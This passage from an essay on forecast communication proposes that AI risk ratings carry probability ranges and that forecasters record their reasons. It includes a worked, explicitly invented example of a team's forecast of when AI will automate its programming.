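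Anthropic could make its ratings easier to understand by printing a probability range beside each word, with a deadline and a definition of the harm. An entry might read "low (between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 over the next year)". This would not require a precise estimate, because the range can be as wide as the company likes, and anyone who can rank "low" above "very low" has some idea of the probabilities. The company might worry that newspapers would quote only the upper end. That concern is fair after what happened to Hubinger's number, but the experiments on IPCC wording suggest that readers who get only a word will make up a number anyway.

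### A sample disclosure

Forecasters should write down their reasons when they make or change a forecast, because they forget them. In his published history, Lifland says his median for AGI moved from 2050 to 2038 between July 2022 and January 2024, but he no longer remembers exactly why. A short statement of reasons at the top of each forecast would give both the author and readers a record.

The example statement below is for an invented team's forecast of automated coding, and all its names and numbers are made up. The team thinks AI now makes its programmers 1.5 times as fast, and that AI able to replace them would make the work 17 times as fast. The gain over working without AI must therefore grow from 0.5 to 16, which takes five doublings. The team expects each doubling to take six months, so the forecast date is 30 months after October 2026. If the final gain needed to be only 8, the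 date would be six months earlier, but if each doubling took nine months, it would be 15 months later. The statement therefore focuses on the doubling time and leaves the factor of 17 to the technical report.

> **Illustration: when will AI be able to do all our programming?**
>
> We think there is a 50% chance that AI will be able to do all our programming without human help by April 2029. We give a 10% chance that this will happen before 2028 and a 10% chance that it will happen after 2036 or never. The date depends most on how quickly AI tools improve. They now make our programmers about 50% faster, and we assume that this gain will double every six months. We cannot settle this from the data. Ana Ruiz, who leads our forecasting, chose six months, but her colleague Tom Beck would have chosen nine, which would move the April 2029 date to July 2030. We will measure the gain again in October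 2027. If Ruiz is right, our programmers should then be working about three times as fast as they would without AI. If they are only a little over twice as fast, we will switch to Beck's assumption and publish the new date.
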